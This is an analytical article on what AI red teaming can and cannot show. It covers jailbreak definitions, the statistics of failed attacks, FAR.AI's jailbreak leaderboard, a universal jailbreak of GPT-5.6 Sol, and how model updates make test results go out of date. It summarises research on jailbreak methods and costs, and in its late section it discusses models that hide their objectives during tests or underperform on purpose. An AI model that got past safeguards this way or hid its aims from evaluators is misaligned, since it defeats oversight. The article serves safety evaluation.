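# The limits of red teaming as a way to assess AI risk: dated findings, dangerous disclosures and the expertise testers need

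## What a red-teaming exercise does and what it is asked to show

Red teaming is a structured search for flaws, dangerous capabilities or routes to misuse in an AI system. People, programs or both play the adversary, trying to get the system to produce something harmful, give away private data or do things its developer never intended. Many AI companies run these exercises on their own models, and outsiders run them too. Governments have also taken up the idea. The 2023 US executive order on AI directed federal agencies to draw up guidelines for red teaming, and Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) counted eight mentions of the practice in the order in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*.

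The term "red teaming" comes from war games. In Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. American planners kept the colours during the Cold War, with red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to find weaknesses in classified computer systems before real attackers did. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recount this history in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, partly to criticise current practice. They argue that red teaming began as a way to question whole plans and the assumptions behind them, but that AI red teams mostly look for faults in a finished model and neglect the people, software and incentives around it.

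### What the testers are testing

A red-teaming result depends on what the testers examined. The model is the trained algorithm alone. The system is the model plus what the developer has built around it, such as standing instructions, filters, an interface and tools the model can use. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. The distinction matters because the system may stop a flaw in the model from reaching users. A version is one combination of model weights (the numbers set during training), instructions, safeguards and tools at the time of the test.

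A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering, limiting who gets access or monitoring use. One common kind is the safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added to its own model. One reads what the user sends, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

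A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks work for a single request, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues explain that universal jailbreaks are more worrying because someone without scientific training who wants to make a weapon needs detailed help at many steps and cannot check whether an answer is right. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is of little use to such a person, but having one that works on nearly every question in a field is in effect the same as having a model with no safeguards.

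Definitions of "universal jailbreak" vary, so two announcements of one may describe attacks of quite different scope. Sharma and colleagues require an attack to succeed on the vast majority of questions within one domain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, applies the term to techniques that override safeguards across a range of categories of harmful request. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its team found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

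Red teams also do two different jobs. They test what a model can do with few safeguards in place, and they test how hard its safeguards are to get past. OpenAI did both before it released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. To test capability, experts had Astra attack a hardened web browser. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws and turned them into a working attack. To test safeguards, OpenAI ran jailbreak tests on cyber requests and reported that Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate is not evidence that the model is harmless, and the browser result does not show that an ordinary user could get the same help.

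How much harm a capability can do also depends on what people could do without it. Capability gain, which many writers call uplift, is what a person can do with the model's help beyond what other available tools already allow. Measuring it requires a comparison, for instance with people who have only a web search. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red teams for seldom including one. According to the paper, the typical exercise ends as soon as harmful content appears, without testing whether anyone could use it.

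### An exercise from threat to decision

The planners begin by choosing a threat. Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking, for each area of testing, what the risk is, whom it affects, and who or what poses it. OpenAI's own staff make the first choice because they have seen the early test results, and outside experts then narrow or widen it. The priorities differ by product. They included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own and seek power for GPT-4, while misleading pictures and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3.

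The company then recruits internal or external testers. Internal testers know the model and can work where trade secrets or legal problems keep others out. External testers may have knowledge the company lacks, such as of regional politics or medicine, and their independence makes the results easier to trust. They may be hand-picked specialists, crowdworkers paid by the hour, or entrants in a public contest. Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, reports a total of 8.5 million red-teaming conversations, by its own count, in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

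OpenAI worked with more than 100 external testers on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that handles speech as well as text and images. The testers spoke 45 languages between them and had backgrounds in 29 countries. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the document that reports how the company tested the model and what it found, describes four phases of testing between early March and late June 2024. The testers worked on different checkpoints, which are saved states of a model during its development.

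| Phase | Testers | What they had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints; single exchanges in audio and text |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards; image input added; longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and release candidates with improved safeguards |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in the iPhone app, in real-time conversation |

A problem found in the first phase is a problem in a model that no customer ever used, though early testing can reveal abilities that later safeguards would hide.

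Testers then probe the model manually, automatically or with a mix of both. In manual testing, people write the prompts themselves and follow up on anything that looks odd. In automated testing, a program generates the attacks, and often another program grades the answers. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) notes that programs produce far more attacks than people do, but tend either to repeat known strategies or to come up with new ones that do not work. OpenAI's researchers tried to correct this by rewarding an attacking model both for succeeding and for differing from its own earlier attempts. In mixed testing, people might write a first set of prompts and a program then generates more from them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists jailbreak testing by internal and external testers, new rounds of automated attacks, and regression tests, which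 check that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods no longer work.

Probing is harder when the system is an agent, meaning a model that uses tools and takes actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that answers politely while it sends private data out through a tool. A tester who reads only the text will miss the leak and pass the agent. Probing is harder still when several agents work together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 researchers and officials contributed, lists red teaming of such groups as research still to be done.

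Somebody must then judge the outputs, and the rule they use can decide the result. In the tests behind *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), testers looked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight harmful questions. A language model graded each answer against a rubric, and an answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of a model without safeguards. With a threshold of 80% instead of half, some of the same answers would have counted as failures.

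Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, advise deciding what counts as a violation before testing begins. They write for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in such testing, but the advice is sensible because the same code can protect a network or break into it. They score the request separately from the response, count refusing a legitimate request as a failure too, and have security experts decide whether what the model built is dangerous.

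The testers write up each finding, usually with the prompt, the answer, a category, a risk rating and the reasons for the rating. At OpenAI, staff then check whether an existing policy covers the behaviour. If none does, they have to write one or change what they want the model to do. The public sees part of this material in a system card, often in a few lines.

After a red-teaming exercise, the developer decides whether to release the system, fix it or hold it back. Feffer and colleagues looked at six well-known exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two Claude models. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision against release. Feffer and colleagues suspect the reason is structural. An internal team has a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking a product, while outsiders might recommend it but often have no power to block the release.

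Developers sometimes delay or restrict releases. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions. Benchmarks, expert assessments and an earlier security incident contributed to that decision, so the decision is hard to attribute to red teaming alone. Ahmad and colleagues want red teaming combined with risk thresholds set by someone outside the company.

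### What the method does well

Red teaming is most useful for finding unexpected behavior, which a person can stumble on while talking to a new system. A benchmark is less suited to this because it is a fixed set of tasks, and its designers must know beforehand what they are looking for.

In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o began answering in an imitation of the user's own voice without being asked. This pointed to a risk of fraud, since a system that can copy a voice from a short clip can help someone impersonate its owner. OpenAI trained the model to use only a few preset voices and added an output classifier that ends the conversation if it detects a different voice. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation from the preset voices, and about one in 25 of its alarms in English was false. OpenAI still describes unintentional voice generation as a weakness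 of the model, but judges the remaining risk to be small because of the safeguards around it. That judgment rests on the samples OpenAI chose to test.

Ahmad and colleagues also give examples from image generators. Testers of OpenAI's DALL-E systems found a category of prompts that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and the company reinforced those defences before deployment. With DALL-E 3, open-ended testing exposed gaps in how the system handled misleading images, explicit content and depictions of self-harm. OpenAI also had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' own, which gave the company an automated test it could rerun on selected topics with little effort.

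In all six cases that Feffer and colleagues studied, red teaming brought out harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

### Uneven practice and the limits OpenAI lists

Feffer and colleagues are much more critical of how people carry out the exercises. They also surveyed 104 research papers and found no agreed definition of red teaming, no common view of who should do it, and no standard for what to disclose. Only half of the six cases led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour. Some experts had six or seven months with a model, while crowdworkers and event visitors had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Testers short of time kept returning to whatever was easy to trigger, so harder areas may have gone untested. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks on which reasonable people disagree, such as what counts as hate speech, and 19 only with harms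 that nearly everyone rejects, such as leaking private data. Feffer and colleagues conclude that red teaming is worth doing, but that offering it as the answer to every worry about AI safety "verges on security theater".

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) come to a similar assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that was guided in part by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They value red teams because they can adapt their attacks to the system being tested, which a benchmark cannot do. But they warn that finding no problems does not imply a low risk, because testers often miss bugs, especially when they have little access or money. They also cite research that questions whether red teaming gives reliable and reproducible results. The outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds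 of attack they get and which tools the model can use, so two competent teams could reach different verdicts on the same model.

OpenAI's white paper has its own list of six limitations. Red teaming costs a great deal of time and money, it can harm testers who must think like attackers and look at disturbing material, and it gives them early access to a model that they may turn to advantage in their own research or business. Those are problems with running an exercise. The rest of the list concerns what the results can tell anyone about risk, and OpenAI named only these three limits when it summarised the paper for the public:

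- Findings date. Models and the systems around them keep changing after the test, so a risk that testers found may have gone, and the exercise may have underrated one that has since grown.
- Findings can be dangerous in themselves. They are an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information: a jailbreak that few people know about can speed up misuse once it gets out. Ahmad and colleagues call for control of information, strict access rules and responsible disclosure.
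- Testers need to know more and more. As models reason better in difficult fields, a person needs more knowledge to judge correctly how risky an answer is. As safeguards improve, breaking them may also take more effort.

Ahmad and colleagues expect better automated methods to save testers' time for the areas that matter most and spare them from reading some of the unpleasant material. However, producing attacks faster does not show whether the chemistry in an answer is right.

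## What a search for flaws establishes about one version of a model

When a red team gets a model to produce something forbidden and can do it again, it has proved that the flaw exists, however the testers chose their prompts and however long they needed. A null result, where testers look for a flaw and find none, proves only that this search did not find a flaw in this version. The version may have no flaws, but it may also have one that is too rare to turn up in a search of that length, or one in a place the testers never looked.

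A successful attack is also limited as evidence. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce nine refusals and then an answer. One success shows that this version can give the answer, but testers have to repeat the prompt to learn how often it will. They also depend on a judge, who may mistake a fluent but useless answer for a dangerous one. A team learns little about how many flaws remain, however many it finds.

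### What 3,000 failed attempts rule out

A short calculation gives the highest success rate that a fruitless search could easily have missed. Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of getting past the safeguards, and that the attempts are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers reject any rate that would have produced such a run of failures less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is the solution of

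(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 medical journal article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and uses it to work out what developers may claim from a test that finds no flaws.

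With 3,000 independent attempts and no success, the upper limit on the true success rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, about one in twenty searches of that length would still find nothing. The true rate may be zero, but the limit is high for a product with millions of users, because a rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 successes in a million similar attempts. It is also high for a single persistent attacker, who at that rate would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts.

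Lowering the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers to one in a million takes three million attempts without a harmful answer, and public test sets are far smaller. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, Kaur calculates, the rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest of the eight test sets in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts, which would lower the limit to one in 701 if the model gave no harmful answers. Developers could publish these limits without running more tests because they already have the counts. Across nine public documents from AI developers, however, Kaur found only one result for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

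Even the number of prompts can mislead, because people who build test sets often write many variants of one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Kaur applies a correction from survey statistics. If the prompts come in families of 25 and the answers within a family are only slightly correlated (a coefficient of 0.1), the set carries as much information as a set of independent prompts 3.4 times smaller. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then carry as much information as about 153 independent ones, and the ceiling would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

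### Why an attacker is not a series of random trials

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent and drawn from a fixed mix. Neither assumption holds for an adaptive attacker, who reads each refusal and changes the next prompt accordingly. The attacker's chance of success may be close to zero for the first thousand attempts and close to one after finding something that works. Therefore, if a program draws three thousand prompts from a fixed list and they all fail, that result puts no limit on a person's chance of success after studying those failures.

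The ceiling covers only "similar attempts", meaning prompts from the same mix that the testers used. Real users and attackers may send a different mix, and without evidence linking the two, a clean result on the testers' prompts sets no ceiling for theirs. Kaur compared AdvBench and a second test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. However, a collection of attacks should look different from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test sets with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also warns that a model which handles images, sound and video can have a very large attack surface, most of which a search with text prompts does not test.

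To deal with adaptive attackers, Kaur proposes counting a whole campaign as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different person to start again with nothing carried over. This rule is sensible, but it leaves few trials to count. Ten separate campaigns that all fail are consistent with a success rate of up to 26% per campaign. (This figure comes from the full equation because 3/n is too rough for so few trials.) Few developers report even ten campaigns that were independent in this sense.

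### Forecasting large-scale risk from a small test

A developer can test a model thousands of times before release, while users may send it billions of requests a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to make up for this difference by learning more from failed attempts. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's models.

A prompt that fails to bring out an unwanted behaviour in testing may still succeed on a later try. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that it brings out the behaviour on any one try. Two prompts may both fail in testing even though one would succeed once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. Testers can measure this probability by repeating a prompt many times or, more quickly, by checking the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

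Most of the danger comes from the few worst prompts, and the worst prompt is likely to be more dangerous when people send more prompts. Jones and colleagues found that this increase follows a regular pattern. They convert each prompt's probability p of producing a harmful response into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. For the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a nearly straight line. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the small test and extend it to the rarer prompts that a larger deployment would contain.

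For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 once in 10,000. On a logarithmic scale that counts the zeros in these odds, the value falls by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it falls by a third again with every tenfold increase in prompts. At 10,000 prompts it would be about 2.7, a 0.2% chance of success. At 100,000 it would be about 1.8, a 1.7% chance, which is far higher than for any prompt in the small test.

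To test the forecasting method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the untuned versions of both. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores, rather than only the highest, did worse.

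A factor of ten is a generous margin, but some forecasts missed by far more. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and errors in that direction give a developer false comfort. Some of this error is unavoidable because the ten highest scores in a small sample depend on luck.

Most of the misuse forecasts also estimated the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This is quick to compute but misses every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

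The larger gap is that the small and large sets came from the same source, so the experiment did not test whether the method can predict the effect of a different kind of prompt. Nobody in the experiment looked at the refusals and tried something cleverer, either. Forecasts of this kind can correct the rule of three for scale, but not for an attacker who learns from refusals. Even the test of scale was limited, because the large sets were at most a thousand times the size of the small ones and far smaller than real traffic. The models also date from 2024.

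OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a related method that uses real conversations. The company took past ChatGPT conversations with the earlier GPT-5.5, had the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new final reply to each, and had a program label the results. From this it predicted, for example, that 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its policy on harassment. When OpenAI tried the procedure on GPT-5.5, for which it knew the true rates, the typical error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer kinds of violation. This is much better than a factor of ten, and the conversations are closer to real use than machine-written prompts. But they are a sample of what ordinary users were already doing, so they don't include an attacker with a new jailbreak.

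### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Early in 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that participants in a first bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, had spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic opened a public challenge that February, and within weeks of the report a participant found a universal jailbreak.

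The bounty's null result applied to an early prototype, while the challenge tested a later system, so the two results do not contradict each other. But they would not have been surprising even for a single version. Thousands of hours of testing may include far fewer independent trials. If each contestant counts as one trial, a contest with 200 independent entrants and no winner is still compatible with a success rate of about 1.5% per entrant. At that rate, a second contest of the same size could easily produce a winner or two with no change to the system.

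The safeguards have improved since, and these tests don't measure the ones Anthropic uses today. They do show that a long search without a successful attack is weak evidence that the next group of attackers will fail.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, ran a more systematic search in the summer of 2026. It tried the same attacks on four leading models and estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak for each (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

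The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. A program combined these at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They tested the jailbreaks on 360 harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed, and the rest were simpler requests with an obvious harmful purpose.

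Testing every combination on every request would have taken too many resources, so the team used three rounds. The first used eight requests per domain, and combinations that succeeded on at least half advanced. The second used 24 new requests with the same threshold. The third used all 72 requests in the domain, and combinations that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks. Automated judges decided whether each answer complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the expected harmful content.

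| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the result proves that their safeguards had flaws that an attacker with these tools could find for the price of a dinner or a cheap flight. In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that anyone could find some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. FAR.AI also claims that $58 bought an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, but this goes too far, because Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for that model in biology, either at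 random or with the expert's help.

The two searches also show that a success rate depends on both the attacker and the model, so a fixed mix of attempts can hide how often a better-chosen set would succeed. Of the random combinations, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. Both searches used the same model and building blocks and differed only in the choice of combinations.

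The $14,200 figure is a statistical estimate, and nobody actually spent that sum on a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in their sample of combinations, so they used the rule of three to estimate how common such jailbreaks could be without appearing in it. From that they calculated what an attacker would have to spend on average to find one. The figure is a lower bound on that average, so a lucky attacker could pay less. It also assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit and picks combinations from it at random.

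The comparison with $58 is also not quite like for like, because that figure is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. When Timm and colleagues apply the more elaborate cost formula to the weaker models as well, it gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges leave out biology, where random search found nothing for any model. The gap remains very wide under either calculation.

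None of the thousand random combinations was a universal jailbreak, so by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still be one. Timm and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at more than 100 million, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. Even within this toolkit, then, the search cannot exclude hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The expert's 500 failures make such a number less plausible, but they give no clean statistical limit because they come from one person's judgment.

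The team also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which it considers especially effective against well-defended models but too expensive to run at this scale. It tested the models only in conversation, without tools, and did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. FAR.AI says the result for the two stronger models is "not a certificate of safety".

### The universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol

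On 3 August, five days after the leaderboard appeared, one of its authors, FAR.AI head Adam Gleave, described a counterexample in a paper with a co-author. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), they write that the latest universal jailbreak of a leading model had got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood the leaderboard's tests, to help with cyberattacks.

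AISI most likely found the universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast, a trade news site, credits AISI with them and reports that they kept working throughout long tasks in which the model found software flaws and built attacks from them. Penligent, a security company, says OpenAI's system card, published on 9 July 2026, supports AISI's finding. If these secondary accounts are right, AISI had its jailbreaks before FAR.AI began testing the model in the week of 13 July.

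On that timeline, all 1,500 attack combinations failed against a model that had a known universal jailbreak, or had had one days earlier. There are two likely explanations. AISI's testers may have used attacks of a kind that FAR.AI's fixed list could not reproduce, especially as they had the model carry out long tasks and not just answer questions. In that case, FAR.AI missed a flaw. Or OpenAI may have fixed the flaw in between, so that the two teams tested different versions. The company states that it reproduces, fixes and retests jailbreaks that people report.

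Different versions of a model can share a name, so the name alone may not show which version a result is about. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an update on 6 August, distinguishes a July and an August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, both in use at the same time in different products. FAR.AI's result can only be about the July version.

Past results should also affect how much weight a new null result gets. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, although attacks have become much harder, as Davies notes in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Given that record, it is reasonable to start by assuming that any new model has a universal jailbreak, and 1,500 failed combinations are too few to overturn that assumption. They are still good evidence that finding one takes more than a list of known tricks and a small budget. OpenAI's own search for universal jailbreaks used more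 than 700,000 GPU hours, which is an impressive effort, but those hours, like the hours spent in Anthropic's contest, can't be counted as independent trials.

### What developers may claim from a clean test

Clean tests still provide some evidence, and Kaur argues that critics who call them worthless have overcorrected. The paper compares the hypothesis that a model gives harmful answers at some worrying rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. A clean test shifts the odds towards the lower rate, and shifts them further when the worrying rate is higher. With 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 1%, a clean test multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. At a worrying rate of 0.1%, it multiplies them by only 1.3, which is close to no evidence. Kaur uses this calculation to tabulate how many independent clean trials each kind of claim requires.

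| Claim | Rate 1% | Rate 0.1% | Rate 0.01% | Rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this rate would pass by luck less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds shift tenfold towards half this rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Existing test sets are large enough for common harms, such as insults in ordinary chat, but can be hundreds of times too small for rare and catastrophic ones. For those, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging the test sets and look for another kind of evidence. Kaur admits that the exact figures depend on assumed rates, but the division between common and rare harms holds for any plausible rates.

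Kaur also claims, more surprisingly, that a clean test is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure when harm is common enough. With 520 prompts, this starts at a worrying rate of about 0.13%. At 1%, a clean test provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer. The arithmetic is right but easy to misread, because at that rate both results favour the safer model. A model with a harm rate of 1% would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, and one with half that rate would give two or three, so a single harmful answer fits the lower rate better. With this test set, one failure counts against the model but is weaker evidence than a clean test in its favour only when the worrying rate is between roughly 0.13% and 0.27%.

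The comparison is also about how often harm occurs, not whether the model can produce it at all. One reproduced failure shows that the model can, but no clean test can show that it can't, as Kaur acknowledges. For help with a weapon, whether the model can produce it at all is usually the question that matters, because one complete answer may be enough. The asymmetry described at the start of this section therefore still holds, though Kaur gives a fair account of when a clean test can put an upper limit on how often a harm occurs.

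A skilled attacker's failure is informative if the attack would probably have succeeded against a dangerous model and failed against a safe one. In Kaur's made-up example, a campaign that breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones gives as much evidence, when it fails once, as about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. A campaign that breaks 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones gives almost no evidence when it fails, so a high success rate alone does not make an attack a useful test.

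To find these percentages, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the flaw or ability they are looking for. FAR.AI's leaderboard comes close to having one. The same combinations broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a broken toolkit doesn't explain the failures against the other two models. But Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are weakly defended, and testers need a control that is well defended except for one known vulnerability. If AISI's jailbreaks still worked in mid-July, GPT-5.6 Sol was such a model, and the toolkit missed the vulnerability.

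### Claims that no test of behaviour can settle

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that recent laws and guidelines, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53, increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or will not escape human control. In their view, red teaming can show that a model has a capability, and can test it for bias or for resistance to specified attacks. It cannot show that a hidden objective is absent, because a model that conceals its aims during testing leaves the same record as a model that has no hidden objective.

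In Kaur's terms, such a test would fail equally often against both kinds of model, so its failure is no evidence of which kind is being tested, even if the testers repeat it many times. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile, though it may still be true, if independent testers cannot check it under comparable conditions or if the evidence does not support inferring the developer's claim from what the testers saw.

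The logic is sound for a model that always recognises a test and never gives itself away. Real models may not do either so reliably, in which case a long clean record is some evidence against concealment, but its strength can't be judged without knowing how often a concealing model would give itself away. "Cannot verify" is therefore fair if verifying means proving, but too strong if it means providing any evidence. Seth and Sankarapu also argue that behaviour cannot support claims about bounds on catastrophic capability. A positive control helps more here, because testers can check their methods on a model known to have the capability. However, it helps only if the model under test is not deliberately underperforming, a weakness that Kaur concedes.

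Seth and Sankarapu want developers to let outside testers examine a model's internal workings as well. They cite experiments in which simple detectors, reading the model's internal activity, caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Those results are promising, but the researchers needed to know which answers were deceptive to measure the detectors' accuracy. If a detector finds nothing in a new model, that is another null result. And if only one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a detector with that error rate would raise about a hundred false alarms for every real case. Seth and Sankarapu do not think the study of model internals is mature enough to close the gap alone.

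## How changes to a model and its safeguards make findings out of date

Even a well-run test covers only the version tested, and developers update their models often. In the year after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. Each update can remove a flaw, bring back an old one or add a new one, and nobody can tell which without testing again.

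### The parts that can change

When a developer switches to a new model's weights, an old jailbreak may stop working because the new model responds differently to the same words. Going back to the old weights restores the old flaws. New weights can also make a harmless failure dangerous. If the old model complied with a harmful request but was too weak at chemistry to give a usable answer, the new model may comply and get the chemistry right.

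Developers also train an existing model further, for instance to make it refuse an attack that testers have reported. Later training meant to make the model more helpful may unintentionally weaken that refusal or produce behaviors that no earlier version had.

Standing instructions, the text a developer puts before every conversation, can change in minutes. Adding one line can close a gap, and shortening the text later may reopen it. A new line can also conflict with what the model learned in training. Companies that build products on a model usually write their own instructions, so the results of a test that used the developer's instructions may not apply to those products.

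Safety classifiers change often by design. Anthropic's log of changes to its safety policy (2026) includes an October 2024 plan to update its classifiers regularly with data from monitoring, bug bounties and red teaming, and the company has since added a new classifier for Claude Fable 5. An update can block an attack that used to work or let through one that used to be blocked. For example, if a classifier blocks everything it scores above 0.5 and the developer raises the threshold to 0.7 because too many biology students complain, attacks that score 0.6 will now get past it.

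A model's tools affect how much harm a bad answer can do. A jailbreak that used to produce an unpleasant paragraph may produce an unauthorised purchase once the model can use a browser. Removing the browser prevents such purchases, but they become possible again if it is restored. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry association, abilities such as operating a computer may need a separate assessment even if the model scores lower than its predecessors on standard tests. More computing time per answer can have a similar effect, since the same weights may then solve harder problems.

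How serious a weakness is also depends on who has access. A weakness that only a few vetted researchers can exploit becomes more serious when the developer opens the same function to everyone, and less serious when the developer restricts it again. Anthropic's 2024 plan also allowed the company to adjust safeguards for partners that pass a background check, so two customers may use the same model on the same day with different protections. A developer that lets customers train the model further also lets them change its weights.

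A product line with two models, three sets of instructions, two classifier settings and four selections of tools has 48 versions, and no red team will test them all. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of the most advanced models, deals with this by defining "model" broadly. For risk assessment, the word covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and any in wide use. This is a sensible way to choose what to test, but testers still have to infer how most combinations behave from the ones they test.

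### Early and late access

A company has to decide which version to give its testers. Ahmad and colleagues compare four stages at which OpenAI can do so.

| What testers get | What the test is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model before release, without safeguards | Shows emerging abilities in time to shape later training | The model is harder to use, may not show its full abilities and lacks the final protections |
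| Model before release, with some safeguards | Tests refusals and abilities added by later training, and helps in designing the filters around the model | Still lacks the protections of the finished product |
| Model before release, with safeguards in the model and the system | Tests some of the filters as well | May lack policy enforcement and the monitoring that detects and responds to misuse |
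| Released product | Tests everything users meet, including tools and enforcement | Results come after users already have access |

Early testing leaves time for repairs, but the version tested is not the one people will use. Ahmad and colleagues warn that some early findings may be impossible to act on, because better abilities or added safeguards in the updated system will make them obsolete. They write that testing after release "fully represents" the product's protections, though this holds only until the next update. By then, every user could already have exploited any flaw the testers find.

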